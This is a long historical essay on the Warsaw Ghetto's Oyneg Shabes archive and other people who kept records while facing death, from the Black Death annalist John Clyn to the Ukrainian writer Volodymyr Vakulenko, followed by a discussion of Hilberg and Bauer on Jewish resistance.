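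Eliyahu Gutkowski, the archive's second secretary, was warier. He wrote in his diary the next day that the slaughter might now stop, but probably wouldn't (quoted in the Jewish Historical Institute's *June 26, 1942. BBC informs about the extermination of Polish Jews*).

The publicity in London lasted a few weeks. Władysław Sikorski, the Polish prime minister, had become the first Allied leader to say publicly that the Germans meant to murder all the Jews. Ignacy Schwarzbart, another Jewish member of the National Council, wrote to Churchill and to every member of parliament, arguing that only immediate reprisals would deter Hitler. The Ministry of Information held a conference on 9 July. On 22 July the Labour Party passed a resolution condemning German atrocities in Poland and Czechoslovakia, but Fleming notes that it did not mention the Jews.

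The mass deportation from Warsaw began that same day, less than four weeks after the broadcast. By August the British press and the BBC were covering the subject much less. One of the few practical measures under discussion was to send food parcels from Lisbon to the ghettos. The British government gave permission that summer, but by late December nobody had sent any, and most of the people in Warsaw who might have received them were dead.

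The answer to Ringelblum's question soon proved to be no. There is no sign that the publicity delayed the trains by even a day. In October, he asked why 300,000 people had let the Germans take them away without a fight, in a passage later published in *Notes from the Warsaw Ghetto* (1958).

The group still kept sending warnings. In November it helped prepare a detailed account of the deportation for the Polish and Allied governments. On 17 December the Allies jointly condemned the extermination of the Jews and promised to punish those responsible, but their declaration included no plan to rescue anyone. The Polish courier Jan Karski had also brought news to London that autumn, so the group can claim at most part of the credit for the declaration.

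### Why the Auschwitz report did more

A later warning probably helped save a great many people. In April 1944 two Slovak Jews, Rudolf Vrba and Alfréd Wetzler, escaped from Auschwitz and returned to Slovakia. Officials of the Jewish council there questioned them separately, checked their story against lists of deportees, and finished a report of about forty pages by the end of the month. It described the gas chambers and included sketches of the camp.

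Copies of the Vrba-Wetzler report reached Jewish leaders in Budapest within days. The mass deportations from Hungary still began on 15 May 1944, and by 9 July Hungarian gendarmes and German officials had sent about 437,000 people away, nearly all of them to Auschwitz. For most Jews in Hungary, this warning failed too. Vrba blamed the leaders in Budapest for keeping it from people who might have refused to board the trains. The historian Yehuda Bauer thought this too simple, arguing that many Hungarian Jews had already heard about the murders but could not bring themselves to believe it, and that they had few places to run to.

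The report had more effect abroad. In June George Mantello, a Jewish businessman working at El Salvador's consulate in Geneva, circulated a summary, and Swiss newspapers printed hundreds of articles. Pope Pius XII, President Roosevelt and the king of Sweden pressured Miklós Horthy, Hungary's head of state. In early July Horthy ordered the deportations to stop, and within days they did. About 200,000 Jews were still in Budapest. Hungarian fascists murdered many of them after the Germans overthrew Horthy that October, but more than 100,000 were alive when the Red Army took the city.

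Historians disagree about how much of this the report achieved. David Kranzler gives most of the credit to Mantello and the Swiss press campaign. Martin Gilbert points out that the Hungarians intercepted a telegram from Bern that proposed bombing government offices in Budapest, and that American aircraft then raided the city by coincidence on 2 July. Horthy also had reasons unrelated to the report. He feared a coup by his own gendarmes, the Allies had landed in Normandy, the Red Army was advancing, and he must have wondered what the victors would do with him. The most likely explanation is that the protests worked because Horthy was already looking for a way out.

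Nobody in Warsaw was in Horthy's position. The Germans had only a small staff for the deportations in Hungary and depended on Hungarian gendarmes for most of the roundups, so a Hungarian leader could stop the trains by withdrawing his men. In Warsaw the Germans ruled directly, and the Polish government was in London. In June 1942 the German armies were still advancing in Russia and North Africa, so a threat of punishment after the war must have sounded rather distant.

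This makes the long delay in getting the news to London seem less decisive. Winer's news took five months to get from Chełmno to the BBC's June programme, about twice as long as the Auschwitz report took to reach the Swiss newspapers. If the Polish underground had hurried, the British public might have had the story four months before the Warsaw deportation instead of four weeks. They would have had more time to protest, but still no one to protest to who could both listen and stop the deportation. In the Ynetnews article, Havi Dreifuss, a historian at Yad Vashem, says that many people, including Jews, found the Chełmno testimonies hard to believe, and that understanding what was happening was still different from being able to do anything about it.

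### Too late for Nuremberg

The members had hoped most openly for justice after the war, but the timing was again unfavorable. The main trial at Nuremberg finished hearing the defendants at the end of August 1946. Searchers found the tin boxes after that, twelve days before the judges began to read their verdict.

Later courts could use the papers, but by then they also had living witnesses. Two other men who had buried the dead at Chełmno, Michał Podchlebnik and Szymon Srebrnik, survived and testified in Jerusalem in 1961 at the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised much of the deportation of Europe's Jews. Judges could question them, which was impossible with Winer's typescript. Ringelblum had wanted German, Polish and Jewish wrongdoers to be judged together, but no court ever did this.

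The group probably had more influence on the courts through Rachel Auerbach than through its papers. In Poland in 1945, she began taking testimony from survivors of Treblinka, much as she had from Krzepicki in the ghetto, and that November she visited the site with a Polish state commission. After emigrating to Israel, she became the first head of Yad Vashem's department for witness testimony in 1954. By 1965 the department had 3,000 testimonies in 15 languages. She thought German documents recorded only the murderers' side, that future prosecutors would need witnesses, and that giving testimony helped survivors recover.

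She had to fight for this. Yad Vashem's directors had a broader idea of what the institution should study, and the quarrel became serious in 1957 and 1958. She kept her department and later gathered testimonies for the Eichmann trial, where she also gave evidence about spiritual life in the ghetto. She would probably have done much of this even if every page under the school had rotted, because she had learned the work in Oyneg Shabes and had survived.

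### What would historians not know?

Historians would still know about Chełmno without the archive, because survivors described it and copies of some of the group's reports survived in London and in Polish underground files. But they would find it much harder to tell what Jews in Warsaw knew about Chełmno, and when.

The official chronicle of the Łódź ghetto shows how misleading the surviving sources could be without the archive. In April 1942 it carried what it presented as the first definite news of people the Germans had deported from the ghetto. They were supposedly in a camp near the town of Koło, where the food was excellent. The camp was Chełmno, and Hersh Wasser had been writing down the truth about it two months earlier. Someone who had only the Łódź chronicle might easily conclude that no Jews in the big ghettos knew what was happening.

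The archive also contains the raw material behind the group's reports, so historians can check them. Five versions of "The Events in Chełmno" survive, besides the text that the members included in a longer report in June. The historian Ruta Sakowska first dated "The Events in Chełmno" to April 1942 because she was using a version that Wasser had updated, but she later corrected herself. The Jewish Historical Institute finds that the members changed the tone of a passage about Jewish collaborators in a report meant for the Polish authorities. They were evidently willing to adjust a warning for its readers, and they kept the other versions for posterity.

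Other papers are the last trace of particular people. *Letters on the Shoah* (Bergman and Ferenc, 2023) includes letters that Róża Kaplan wrote to her husband and brother from the small town of Krośniewice in January and February 1942. The Germans soon sent the town's Jews to Chełmno.

For Warsaw, the loss would have been even greater, because the fighting of 1943 and 1944 destroyed so many of the city's other records. Kassow doubts that Yisrael Gutman could have written his history of the Warsaw Ghetto without the archive. He also sees Ringelblum's approach in the work of later Israeli historians, who focused less on the killers and more on the ghettos as working societies with an economy, politics and a culture, as Ringelblum had intended.

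### The readers who came

Kassow thinks Ringelblum originally meant the big study of ghetto life to help the Jews of Poland after the war. It would teach them to take more pride in Yiddish, trust ordinary people, and think less of the wealthy families who had failed them. But few Polish Jews survived, and most survivors soon left the country, so Poland had no large Yiddish-speaking public to learn these lessons.

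Most people who came to read the archive needed translations, and for a long time there were few. UNESCO added the archive to its Memory of the World register in 1999. Kassow's history of the group came out in 2007, and an English catalogue of more than 500 pages followed in 2009. When a French translation of Kassow's book appeared in 2011, 65 years after the searchers found the boxes, the French media seemed to be discovering the archive for the first time, according to Books and Ideas. A documentary about it came out in 2019, and a museum in Munich held an exhibition about it from June 2023 to January 2024.

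The Jewish Historical Institute has been publishing the whole collection in Polish, and parts of it in English. Its newer edition of Ringelblum's notes includes lists of people who died and people who survived the deportations, which had never appeared in Polish. In 2024 Kassow published an English translation of Auerbach's memoir of the group and its world.

Some later uses of the archive had little to do with its leaders' plans. The Ynetnews article uses Winer's testimony in a present-day argument about national credit. Polish schools teach that Karski and the resistance fighter Witold Pilecki were the first to alert the West, but the article argues that Jewish escapees did so months earlier. Ringelblum, who had complained about Polish silence in 1942, might have welcomed this argument, though he could not have known whom Poland would come to regard as heroes.

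The sermons would perhaps have surprised him more. Rabbi Kalonymus Kalman Shapira preached in the ghetto until July 1942, trying to explain to his followers how God could allow what was happening to them. His manuscript was buried with the archive, and his students published it in 1960. Religious Jews still study the book, a work of Hasidic theology preserved by a group led by a secular Marxist.

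## Who else has kept records without expecting to survive?

Almost six hundred years before Ringelblum began taking notes, a Franciscan friar named John Clyn kept annals in Kilkenny, in the south-east of Ireland. Most entries are fairly dry, recording which lord had burned which castle, who had died and what grain cost. Richard Butler, who edited the annals in 1849, called such entries "the ashes of history". His introduction and Clyn's Latin are in an online edition, *Annalium Hiberniae Chronicon ad annum MCCCXLIX* (2003).

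### The friar's spare parchment

In the summer of 1348 the Black Death reached the ports near Dublin. Clyn had heard that it came from the east, where it had killed enormous numbers of people. He had also heard that the churchyards were full in Avignon, where the pope lived, and that people had buried 50,000 bodies in a new cemetery there in about two months. He put the dead in Dublin at 14,000 between August and Christmas. Forty-eight friars of his own order had died in Dublin and Drogheda, and by early March eight of Kilkenny's Dominicans were dead too. He wrote that it was rare for only one person in a house to die.

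At this point he explained that he had written down what he had seen himself or learned from trustworthy people, so that it would not be forgotten. He was now waiting among the dead for death to come, and was leaving parchment so that someone could continue the work, "if haply any man survive". Nobody was hunting for the annals, so he had no need to hide them. Because he had nobody to accuse, Margalit would not count him as a moral witness, just as he excludes the flood survivor.

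Clyn seems to have thought it possible that everyone would die, but he can't have been sure. A little earlier he had copied out a prophecy of wars, famine and mass death, followed by world peace, fifteen years of good harvests and then news of the Antichrist. The prophecy implies that some people would survive, but he passed it on as hearsay, so it proves little about what he believed. The parchment he set aside is better evidence, because writing materials were not abundant in Ireland, according to Butler, and Clyn would hardly have spared any if he had thought there was no chance of a reader.

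He lived for at least another three months. In his entry for 1349, he gives the prices of wax, pepper and ginger and mourns a local lord, Sir Fulk de la Frene, who died that June. A copyist then noted that the author seems to have died. Maria Kelly, in History Ireland's *'Unheard-of Mortality'….The Black Death in Ireland*, thinks the plague very likely killed him, though he may simply have stopped writing.

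Someone added a few lines to Clyn's work, recording further plagues in 1362, 1373, 1382 and 1391, a killing, and a friar's capture at sea. The friary's original book has since disappeared, and the text survives mainly because antiquaries had it copied in the seventeenth century. Clyn's account still reached later readers, as he had asked, and Kelly's article in History Ireland treats him as virtually the only eyewitness to the Black Death in Ireland. Kelly puts the death rate in the more crowded areas at 40 to 50 per cent, so many more potential readers survived than Clyn had feared.

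### The doctors who measured hunger

The doctors of the Warsaw Ghetto wrote for a more definite reader, the medical profession. In February 1942 more than twenty doctors and laboratory technicians began to study what starvation does to the body, under Israel Milejkowski, who ran the Jewish council's health department. *Research on Starvation in the Warsaw Ghetto* (Janczewska, 2010) describes how they worked. Czerniaków, the head of the council, supported the study and went to see an autopsy. The doctors and technicians kept the study secret from the Germans. SS and Gestapo men searched the hospital for scientific notes and warned that Jews had no right to do scholarly work.

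The team wanted patients who were starving but had no other disease, and found most of them in the refugee shelters. Hemstreet and Weisz (2024), in *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding*, put the number of patients at 100. The doctors measured blood sugar after injections of insulin and adrenaline, sampled bone marrow and stomach juices, and recorded the heart's electrical activity. Emil Apfelbaum timed the circulation by injecting a red dye into a vein and then taking twenty blood samples, two or three seconds apart. The autopsies took place in a cemetery shed where bodies awaited mass burial. The published statistics cover 492 autopsies, including some from before the study began.

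The doctors estimated that people in the ghetto were getting about 800 calories a day. They saw surprisingly little scurvy, night blindness or rickets, which come from vitamin deficiencies, but they did see bones soften as the body used up its minerals. Starving patients absorbed sugar quickly up to the end. Fitzpatrick and Rosenberg, in *Merry Fitzpatrick and Irv Rosenberg rediscover book on starvation in Warsaw Ghetto*, take this to mean that energy mattered more than any particular nutrient. The ghetto doctor Michał Szejnman tried treating his patients' anaemia with raw animal blood, iron, liver, yeast and transfusions, and concluded that the only rational treatment for hunger was food. Ringelblum, who knew of the research, wrote that the only remedy was for the Germans to leave Poland.

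Janczewska admires the study but is uneasy about it. For one test the doctors gave three patients four hard-boiled eggs a day for a week and three others 300 grams of sugar a day. They must have known what it meant to choose those six. Another doctor, Szymon Fajgenblat, complained that his work was frustrating because patients disliked having their eyes examined. Janczewska reads his complaint as a rare trace of what the starving wanted. She thinks it would be anachronistic to condemn the doctors for not asking consent, and the hospital did give patients a bed and 1,100 calories a day, more than they would have had in the shelters. Still, some of the burden of making this record fell on patients who had no say in it and whose names, unlike the authors', nobody kept.

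The mass deportation interrupted the work in July 1942. The remaining doctors resumed it that autumn and hoped to finish by February, but the Germans' return in January 1943 stopped them, and four completed articles vanished. Shortly before the uprising, the doctors smuggled the other six to Witold Orłowski, a professor of medicine on the other side of the wall. According to Fitzpatrick and Rosenberg, a sympathiser buried the manuscript in a hospital cemetery. The American Jewish Joint Distribution Committee, Ringelblum's old employer, published it in 1946. Five of the six main authors had not survived the war, and Apfelbaum, who edited the book, died shortly before it appeared. Milejkowski died at Treblinka in 1943, according to Hektoen International (2022).

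Milejkowski wrote his preface when most of the ghetto was already empty. "I hold my pen in my hand and death stares into my room," he wrote. He predicted that the silence around him would one day shake the world's conscience, but he also addressed his colleagues, many of whom were already dead. He told them that through their work they could answer the henchman with Horace's line *Non omnis moriar*, "I shall not wholly die". The dead could not read this, so it comes close to affirmation without a reader, although the book was meant for the living.

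The book came too late for the people it could have helped most. When British troops entered the Bergen-Belsen camp in April 1945, soldiers gave starving prisoners rich food and chocolate. Estimates of the share who died in the first few days range from nearly a quarter to more than 30 per cent. The Warsaw doctors had seen that when a starved patient is suddenly fed, the metabolism recovers faster than the circulation, which overloads the weakened heart. Hektoen International suggests that their findings might have prevented some of these deaths. That seems plausible, but nobody can say how many, because typhus and tuberculosis were also killing people there and, as Hemstreet and Weisz point out, no precise medical records exist. Janet Vaughan, one of the doctors at Belsen, later admitted that small amounts of food had been the best treatment.

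The findings have at least kept their scientific value, because no ethical researcher could starve volunteers as severely as the Germans starved the people of the ghetto. In the other major study of the period, at the University of Minnesota, 36 volunteers lived on 1,600 to 1,800 calories a day and lost no more than a quarter of their weight.

### Manuscripts in the ground at Auschwitz

Zalman Gradowski, Leib Langfus and Zalman Lewental belonged to the Sonderkommando, the prisoners whom the SS forced to work in the undressing rooms, gas chambers and crematoria at Auschwitz-Birkenau. They knew more than almost any other prisoners about how the murders were done, which gave the SS a strong reason to kill them too. The website PHDN describes a text by one member of the squad, who wrote that the last 170 men were about to leave their quarters and were sure they were going to their deaths.

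All three wrote in Yiddish and hid their pages in makeshift containers near the crematoria, according to Yad Vashem's *Hourban*. Lewental put 65 sheets in a glass jar. In a passage quoted on the web page *Scrolls of Auschwitz*, he wrote that he was sure the history of Auschwitz as a place of extermination would not be "sufficiently well handed down to the world". Gradowski urged whoever found his papers to keep digging, because others had buried documents there too.

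Marcel Nadjary, a Greek Jew in the same squad, wrote a letter to particular people he had left in Greece. Slate's *Pages from the Scrolls of Auschwitz Buried by the Sonderkommando* (2016) contrasts him with Langfus and Lewental, Polish Jews whose whole world the Germans had destroyed. Nadjary wrote "Greece" in capital letters and had some hope for his country's future, though not for his own. He did survive, but his letter stayed in the ground until 1980, after his death, and most of it was illegible by then. The historian Pavel Polian worked on the Sonderkommando texts for ten years, and DW's *Suffering the 'mind cannot imagine'* reports that nearly all of Nadjary's words are now readable, including his estimate that a human being leaves about 640 grams of ash.

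People found the manuscripts one at a time over 35 years, some by accident and some by searching. The first was found in 1945, soon after the Red Army arrived, and Lewental's jar was found in 1962. Another manuscript lay in an attic until 1970, when the finder's brother handed it in. According to Holocaust Controversies' *The contemporary Sonderkommando handwritings* (2015), a text by Langfus found in 1952 is now missing. The blog also quotes a scholar who criticizes Ber Mark, the editor of the best-known anthology, who passed over a letter by another prisoner, Chaim Herman. The scholar suspects that editors sometimes used such material to support ideals they already held.

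In July 1961 searchers at Birkenau dug up a diary from the Łódź Ghetto together with a commentary signed by Lewental. Somebody had presumably carried the diary from Łódź to the camp. Lewental, who expected to die, had read a stranger's record and tried to pass it on.

### The official chroniclers of Łódź

The main record of the Łódź Ghetto is a daily chronicle that staff in the Jewish administration's archives department compiled from January 1941 to the end of July 1944. The Kirkus review of *The Chronicle of the Lodz Ghetto, 1941-1944* says its regular headings included suicides, hunger, workshop news and a section of rumours called "People Are Saying". Mordechai Chaim Rumkowski, the autocratic head of the ghetto's Jewish council, had authorised the department. In a 1944 passage reproduced by Centrum Dialogu, the chronicler Oskar Singer wrote that Rumkowski wanted the department to gather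 material quietly for a future history of the ghetto.

The Museum of Tolerance's *The Agony of the Lodz Ghetto, 1941-1944* says the chroniclers wrote in secret, under threat of severe punishment if the Germans found out, yet their chronicle reflected the official side of ghetto life. They were writing for posterity, but had to remember that Rumkowski might read the text first and that the Germans might get hold of it.

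Their entries are correspondingly flat. *A ghetto's document of despair*, a newspaper review of the English edition, points out some of their hints about what was happening to people the Germans had deported. The Germans stopped allowing baggage on the trains. Heaps of used underclothes arrived in the ghetto for cleaning and repair, with the ghetto's own banknotes still in some of the pockets. The reviewer finds it impossible to believe that Rumkowski, at least, did not understand.

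It is much harder to say what the chroniclers themselves understood. Their cheerful item of April 1942 about the camp near Koło, which was really Chełmno, may reflect ignorance, caution or wishful thinking, and the text alone doesn't show which. It is also unclear when they stopped expecting to survive, or whether they ever did, so they are the weakest fit among these cases. None of the eight chroniclers named by the Museum of Tolerance survived the war. The last entry is dated 30 July 1944, and the Germans emptied the ghetto in August.

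The archive survived almost intact. According to Yad Vashem's *Zonabend Collection*, Nachman Zonabend was a Jewish prisoner whom the Germans had put to work clearing the ghetto. He slipped into the building where the papers were, took them out at the risk of his life and hid them until the war ended. Lucjan Dobroszycki, who had survived the ghetto, edited the first English version, which contains about a third of the text. A complete critical edition, in five volumes, did not come out until 2009, the Jewish Historical Institute notes.

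### The diary under the cherry tree

Volodymyr Vakulenko wrote children's books in Kapytolivka, a village near Izium in eastern Ukraine that Russian forces occupied in March 2022. He kept a diary of the occupation. Its 36 pages describe the first battles, the shelling of the town, his volunteer work and his fear for his son's life, according to the historian Tetiana Ihoshyna, quoted in Gwara Media's *Reading on the Ladder event dedicated to writer Vakulenko killed in Izium*.

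Russian soldiers abducted him and let him go. He then buried the diary under a cherry tree in his garden and told his father to "give it to our people when they come", according to PEN America's *As Long as a Writer Is Read, He's Alive*. He evidently thought the Ukrainian army would return, whether or not he was there to see it. "He wanted Ukrainians to read it," his father told NPR (2023). Russian forces took the diarist away again on 24 March, and his family never saw him alive after that.

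The army retook the area that September. Victoria Amelina, a novelist who had begun documenting Russian war crimes for the group Truth Hounds, came to the village to interview people. She had met Vakulenko at literary festivals. His father told her about the diary but wasn't sure where to dig. She found it before he did, muddy but safe in a roll of cellophane, according to The Economist's *Victoria Amelina explored a land of atrocities and secrets*. Investigators later identified a body from one of about 400 graves as Vakulenko's. Conservators at a literary museum in Kharkiv restored the damp pages, and a Kharkiv publisher released them with some of his poems and a foreword by Amelina.

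She was in a pizza restaurant in Kramatorsk when a Russian missile hit it, and she died of her injuries on 1 July 2023. Her unfinished book about women recording the war, *Looking at Women Looking at War*, was published in 2025. In May 2024 Russian missiles struck the plant that had printed Vakulenko's diary, killing seven employees, according to Artdaily's *The buried book that helped Ukraine's literary revival*, but the diary was still on sale.

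Amelina was in danger, like everyone within range of the missiles, but she had no particular reason to think she was about to die. Wutsdorff (2026), in *Dokumente des Krieges*, prints a poem Amelina wrote in April 2022, in which an air-raid alarm feels as though the whole country were being led out to be shot, though only one person is the target. Her case is closer to that of someone who takes an ordinary risk to keep a record than to Lewental's.

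### Who they thought would be left

All these people except Clyn assumed that the world outside the disaster would go on. The Warsaw doctors expected that there would still be medical schools, and Vakulenko expected that there would still be a Ukraine. Even Lewental, who had as much reason to despair as anyone, must have assumed this, since he worried that the world would get the story wrong.

These record-keepers also seem to have written for whoever they thought would survive. Nadjary's country was still there, so he could write to people by name. Vakulenko, whose village was occupied but whose government was still fighting, wrote for his compatriots. Langfus and Lewental had lost the communities they came from, and Lewental wrote for the world at large. Clyn, who wondered whether anyone would live, could only appeal to some descendant of Adam. There are too few cases to establish a rule,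 but the pattern is plausible.

A doctor treating famine victims can use the Warsaw measurements without caring about Warsaw or knowing who Milejkowski was, whereas Vakulenko's pages depend on readers caring about him or about what happened in his village. The scientific record is therefore less fragile in one way, because strangers have a selfish reason to read it. But it preserves very little of the patients it describes, who are not even named. Oyneg Shabes wanted to reach both kinds of reader, and also a court. None of the other record keepers seems to have written mainly for judges, though Amelina was collecting evidence for them when she heard about the diary.

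Working inside an official body helped people keep records but could limit what they wrote. The Łódź chroniclers had an office, salaries, access to documents and more than three years of nearly continuous entries, but they could not write plainly about where the trains went. The Sonderkommando writers had none of these advantages, but they expected the SS to kill them whatever they wrote, so they had little reason to hold back. The Warsaw doctors were in the best position, because the Jewish council protected them and Czerniaków did not need them to be discreet about medical findings such as blood sugar levels.

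In most of these cases the record survived because someone else knew about it, which seems to have mattered more than a good hiding place. Vakulenko told his father, the doctors relied on Orłowski, and Zonabend knew where the Łódź papers were. The organisers of an underground archive in the Białystok ghetto got papers to someone outside. The Auschwitz manuscripts are the exception. Their writers mostly had to trust that somebody would dig, and some of the manuscripts took decades to find.

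### The records nobody found

All of this rests on records that somebody recovered, and nobody knows how many others there were. DW reports that Polian counts nine Sonderkommando documents by five authors, while the *Scrolls of Auschwitz* page gives an estimate of almost twenty manuscripts. The figures may differ partly because loose sheets were counted differently, and neither shows how many manuscripts the prisoners buried. The man who wrote about the last 170 of his squad said he had hidden other manuscripts in the grounds of two crematoria.

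Four of the Warsaw doctors' ten articles are lost, and so is one of the three Oyneg Shabes caches. Historians know about these losses only because the rest of each collection survived. Where a diary rotted completely and everyone who had heard of it died, no trace remains to count. The true share of lost records must be higher than these examples suggest, perhaps much higher, and there is no way to estimate it.

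This makes keeping a record look more effective than it was. Someone who reads about Vakulenko's cherry tree could easily conclude that buried diaries are usually found. The surviving records are also not a random sample. People with contacts outside, a waterproof container or the backing of a respected institution had a better chance of leaving a record that survived than a refugee writing alone in a shelter.

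The recovered records are also a biased guide to whether people ever bear witness without hoping for a reader. Someone who writes without that hope has little reason to take care over the jar that holds the pages or to tell a relative where it is, as someone who expected to be read would, so those pages are the most likely to have disappeared. This may be part of the reason nearly all the recovered records assume a reader.

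## In the ghettos, did recording take the place of resistance?

In the summer of 1942, while members of Oyneg Shabes packed their papers into boxes, the Germans sent most of the ghetto's people to Treblinka and met almost no armed resistance. The recording and the lack of resistance may seem connected, since someone who writes for posterity may already have accepted death, and the hours spent copying testimonies by hand could have gone into finding guns or ways out of the ghetto.

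Historians have mostly argued about a broader charge, that the Jews of Europe as a whole failed to resist. This dispute matters for the archive because its members were among those accused and left some of the best evidence of what Jews did.

### Hilberg on compliance

The political scientist Raul Hilberg made the charge most influentially in *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961), which became the standard work on how the Germans organised the genocide. Browning explains in *The Revised Hilberg* that Hilberg thought two thousand years of exile had taught Jews to meet persecution with "alleviation" and "compliance", reducing the harm where they could and otherwise obeying. This had usually served them well against persecutors who did not want to kill them all, and they kept to it when the Germans did. Hilberg counted only armed resistance as resistance, and he considered it rare, always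 a last resort, and of no consequence to the outcome.

In the 1985 revised edition he distinguished between individuals, who obeyed German instructions by reflex, and the Jewish councils, whose obedience put the community's resources into German hands. He did not think the council leaders were corrupt, but he thought even an honest and efficient council helped the Germans, because they could use those qualities too. He blamed a failure of perception, and thought most Jews had deceived themselves more than the Germans had deceived them.

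Hilberg had put this more harshly in 1958, after Yad Vashem declined to co-publish the book. In its letter, Yad Vashem complained that he relied almost entirely on German sources and had misjudged Jewish resistance. He replied that five million Jews had failed to resist, actively or passively, and that "centuries of historical conditioning had produced this catastrophic response". *Getting it Right, Getting it Wrong* (Michman, 2017) prints the exchange. Michman's father signed Yad Vashem's refusal, so he has a family interest in the quarrel, but he quotes both sides at length.

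Hilberg also wrote that he had worked alone, without assistants or translators, and had set out to read the German documents. That is a reasonable excuse in a book about the Germans, but it makes his claims about the Jews much weaker. Yuri Suhl, whose 1968 anthology on Jewish resistance included several first-hand accounts, argued that Hilberg had found little resistance because he had not looked for Jewish sources, according to *Jewish Resistance to the Nazis* (2013). German files mostly record the resistance that Germans noticed. The Gestapo never found Oyneg Shabes, so someone working only from police records might not know that it existed. Browning admires Hilberg's book enormously, but thinks critics are right to contrast its careful conclusions about the Germans with its sweeping ones about the Jews.

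Hilberg's theory fits some of what the archive's members did. Many of them worked for the Aleynhilf, whose soup kitchens were a literal form of alleviation, and Hilberg argued that whatever kept a ghetto going also served a German purpose. But it's hard to see how a secret file on German crimes served any German purpose. At most, the theory supports the complaint that people working on the archive could have been doing something more useful.

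### Bauer and amidah

The Israeli historian Yehuda Bauer answered Hilberg partly by widening the definition of resistance. He used the Hebrew word *amidah*, which means roughly "standing up against". English writers usually translate it as "resistance", but it also suggests steadfastness.

In *Between Meir Dworzecki and Yehiel Dinur*, Rogovin (2017) traces the term to a 1968 conference at Yad Vashem. Meir Dworzecki, a survivor and historian, used it there for everything Jews did to thwart the Germans' attempt to destroy them or to dehumanize them first. He was especially interested in small acts of kindness, such as a starving man sharing his soup, because survivors often didn't think to mention them. Bauer's definition from the 1970s was narrower. It covered any group action consciously taken against known or suspected laws, actions or intentions that the Germans and their helpers directed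 against Jews. He later conceded that this left out people who resisted alone.

Bauer's definition covers food smuggling and secret schools. It also easily covers Oyneg Shabes, whose members acted together, in secret, and against what they took to be German intentions. In an interview with Yad Vashem (1998), he said unarmed resistance of this kind was much more widespread than armed resistance. He put armed resistance "on the margins of the Holocaust" and didn't claim it did the Germans much harm, though he estimated that about 30,000 Jews fought as partisans in the forests of Eastern Europe and that armed groups formed in some 65 ghettos in what is now Belarus.

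Hilberg and Bauer disagreed less about the military facts than about how to judge resistance. Hilberg judged it by its effect on the German operation. Bauer thought this was the wrong test because the people who resisted often had a different purpose.

Some of Bauer's colleagues thought the word "resistance" was being used too broadly. Lucy Dawidowicz, reviewing the 1968 conference, complained that speakers were straining its meaning to show that Jews had resisted more than people believed. Sara Neshamit, a survivor, told the conference that not everything a person did to stay alive was resistance.

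The wide definition has advantages. A child who crawled through the wall for potatoes risked being shot, and it seems wrong to call this compliance because the child was unarmed. The definition also includes people who could hardly have fought, such as mothers of small children, and it leads historians to Jewish sources to learn what these people did.

But the wide definition of resistance can also settle a question that should depend on evidence. If recording counts as resistance, then it did not take the place of resistance. Someone who suspects that the archive drew people away from fighting will not find this very satisfying. The wide definition also does little to explain why some ghettos rose up and others did not, because nearly all of them resisted by that definition. To test the charge, one has to separate recording from armed resistance and ask whether recording got in the way of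 fighting.

### Ringelblum's reproach

Ringelblum found little comfort in unarmed resistance after the deportations. His notes of 15 October 1942 begin with the heading "Why?". He asks how roughly 50 SS men, with some 200 Ukrainian guards and as many Latvians, could have taken so many people without losing a man. In the English version, *On 15 October, Ringelblum looks back at the terrible summer* (1958), he asks why "we" did not resist. Batorski (2022), translating the same passage from a Polish edition in *I could not grasp the immensity of our misery*, uses "they", which sounds much less like a confession.

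The rest of the entry seems to be rough notes toward an answer. Ringelblum writes that the German workshops, where people had gone for safety, became traps, and that some of the owners co-operated with the SS. Jewish policemen took bribes of more than 100 zlotys a head to let people go. Hundreds of families went to the trains together because of the children. According to Batorski, Ringelblum later stressed hunger, deception and the speed of the operation. He also thought the Germans had exploited people's decency, since people went with children and parents they refused to abandon.

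In an entry of 5 December, which the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung prints, he plainly reproached himself. Everyone he spoke to now agreed that they should have gone into the streets, burnt everything and broken through the walls. He reckoned that the Germans would have killed tens of thousands of people in revenge, but not 300,000. He wrote that they felt ashamed before themselves and the world because "our obedience accomplished absolutely nothing".

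His calculation was probably too optimistic. According to Bauer, people tried to collect arms during the deportations, but in early September the Germans arrested leaders of the underground and seized its few weapons. When people in the ghetto did fight the following spring, the Germans still killed or deported most of those living there.

Ringelblum does not include the archive's work among his explanations in either entry. He was not a neutral judge of it, but he was willing to blame Jewish institutions, and his October notes were private, so the omission is some evidence that recording did not take the place of resistance.

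He also writes that "black pessimism" had taken hold by December, and he calls the Jews of Warsaw *morituri*, Latin for people about to die. In the same paragraph he says that most of them were now prepared to resist, with knives and acid if necessary. He thought they had obeyed in the summer, when they were less certain of death.

### The archive and the fighters

The archive's leaders and the armed underground knew each other well. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, Ringelblum was a close friend of the leaders of Ha-Shomer ha-Tsa'ir, a Zionist youth movement. One of them, Mordechai Anielewicz, became commander of the Jewish Fighting Organization, the larger of the ghetto's two armed groups. Two others, Shmuel Breslaw and Joseph Kaplan, sat on the executive committee of Oyneg Shabes and helped found the Jewish Fighting Organization during the deportations. The Germans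 killed both men that September. Gutkowski was the archive's contact with another youth movement, Dror.

The Mémorial de la Shoah says that from the autumn of 1942 Ringelblum, Wasser and Gutkowski took part in the Jewish coordination committee, a kind of underground government. Ringelblum and several colleagues also joined a committee that raised money for the fighters, according to the Jewish Historical Institute's *A handful of doomed in a hopeless fight*.

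Ringelblum visited the fighters shortly before the uprising and later described what he saw. At 32 Świętojerska Street, ten armed members of the Jewish Fighting Organization lived day and night in a two-room flat three floors above a post of German factory guards. Visitors had to come through the attics of neighbouring houses and knock in an agreed way. Members of Oyneg Shabes buried their last cache on the same street, at number 34.

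He also saw the headquarters of the smaller and better-armed Jewish Military Union, where rifles, revolvers and German uniforms hung in large rooms. While he was there, its leaders bought weapons for 250,000 zlotys. A machine gun cost 40,000.

These prices are a good reason to doubt that the archive used up resources the fighters needed. The fighters were short of guns far more than of people. *The Forgotten Resistance* (Lehnstaedt, 2025) estimates that the two groups together had at most 600 men and women. The Jewish Fighting Organization had two rifles and several hundred pistols, with no more than 10 to 15 shots for each person. Another dozen historians and teachers would have had few weapons to use. Almost all the organization's fighters were between 19 and 25, while the archive relied heavily on older people with families. The money Oyneg Shabes spent on paper and wages might have bought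 some weapons, but its members also helped raise much larger sums to buy them.

Graber and Grzywacz are the obvious exceptions, since at 19 and 17 they would have been plausible recruits. But when the Germans took them in early August 1942, the Jewish Fighting Organization was about a week old and had almost no weapons. Their teacher, Lichtensztajn, lived long enough to join the preparations for the uprising.

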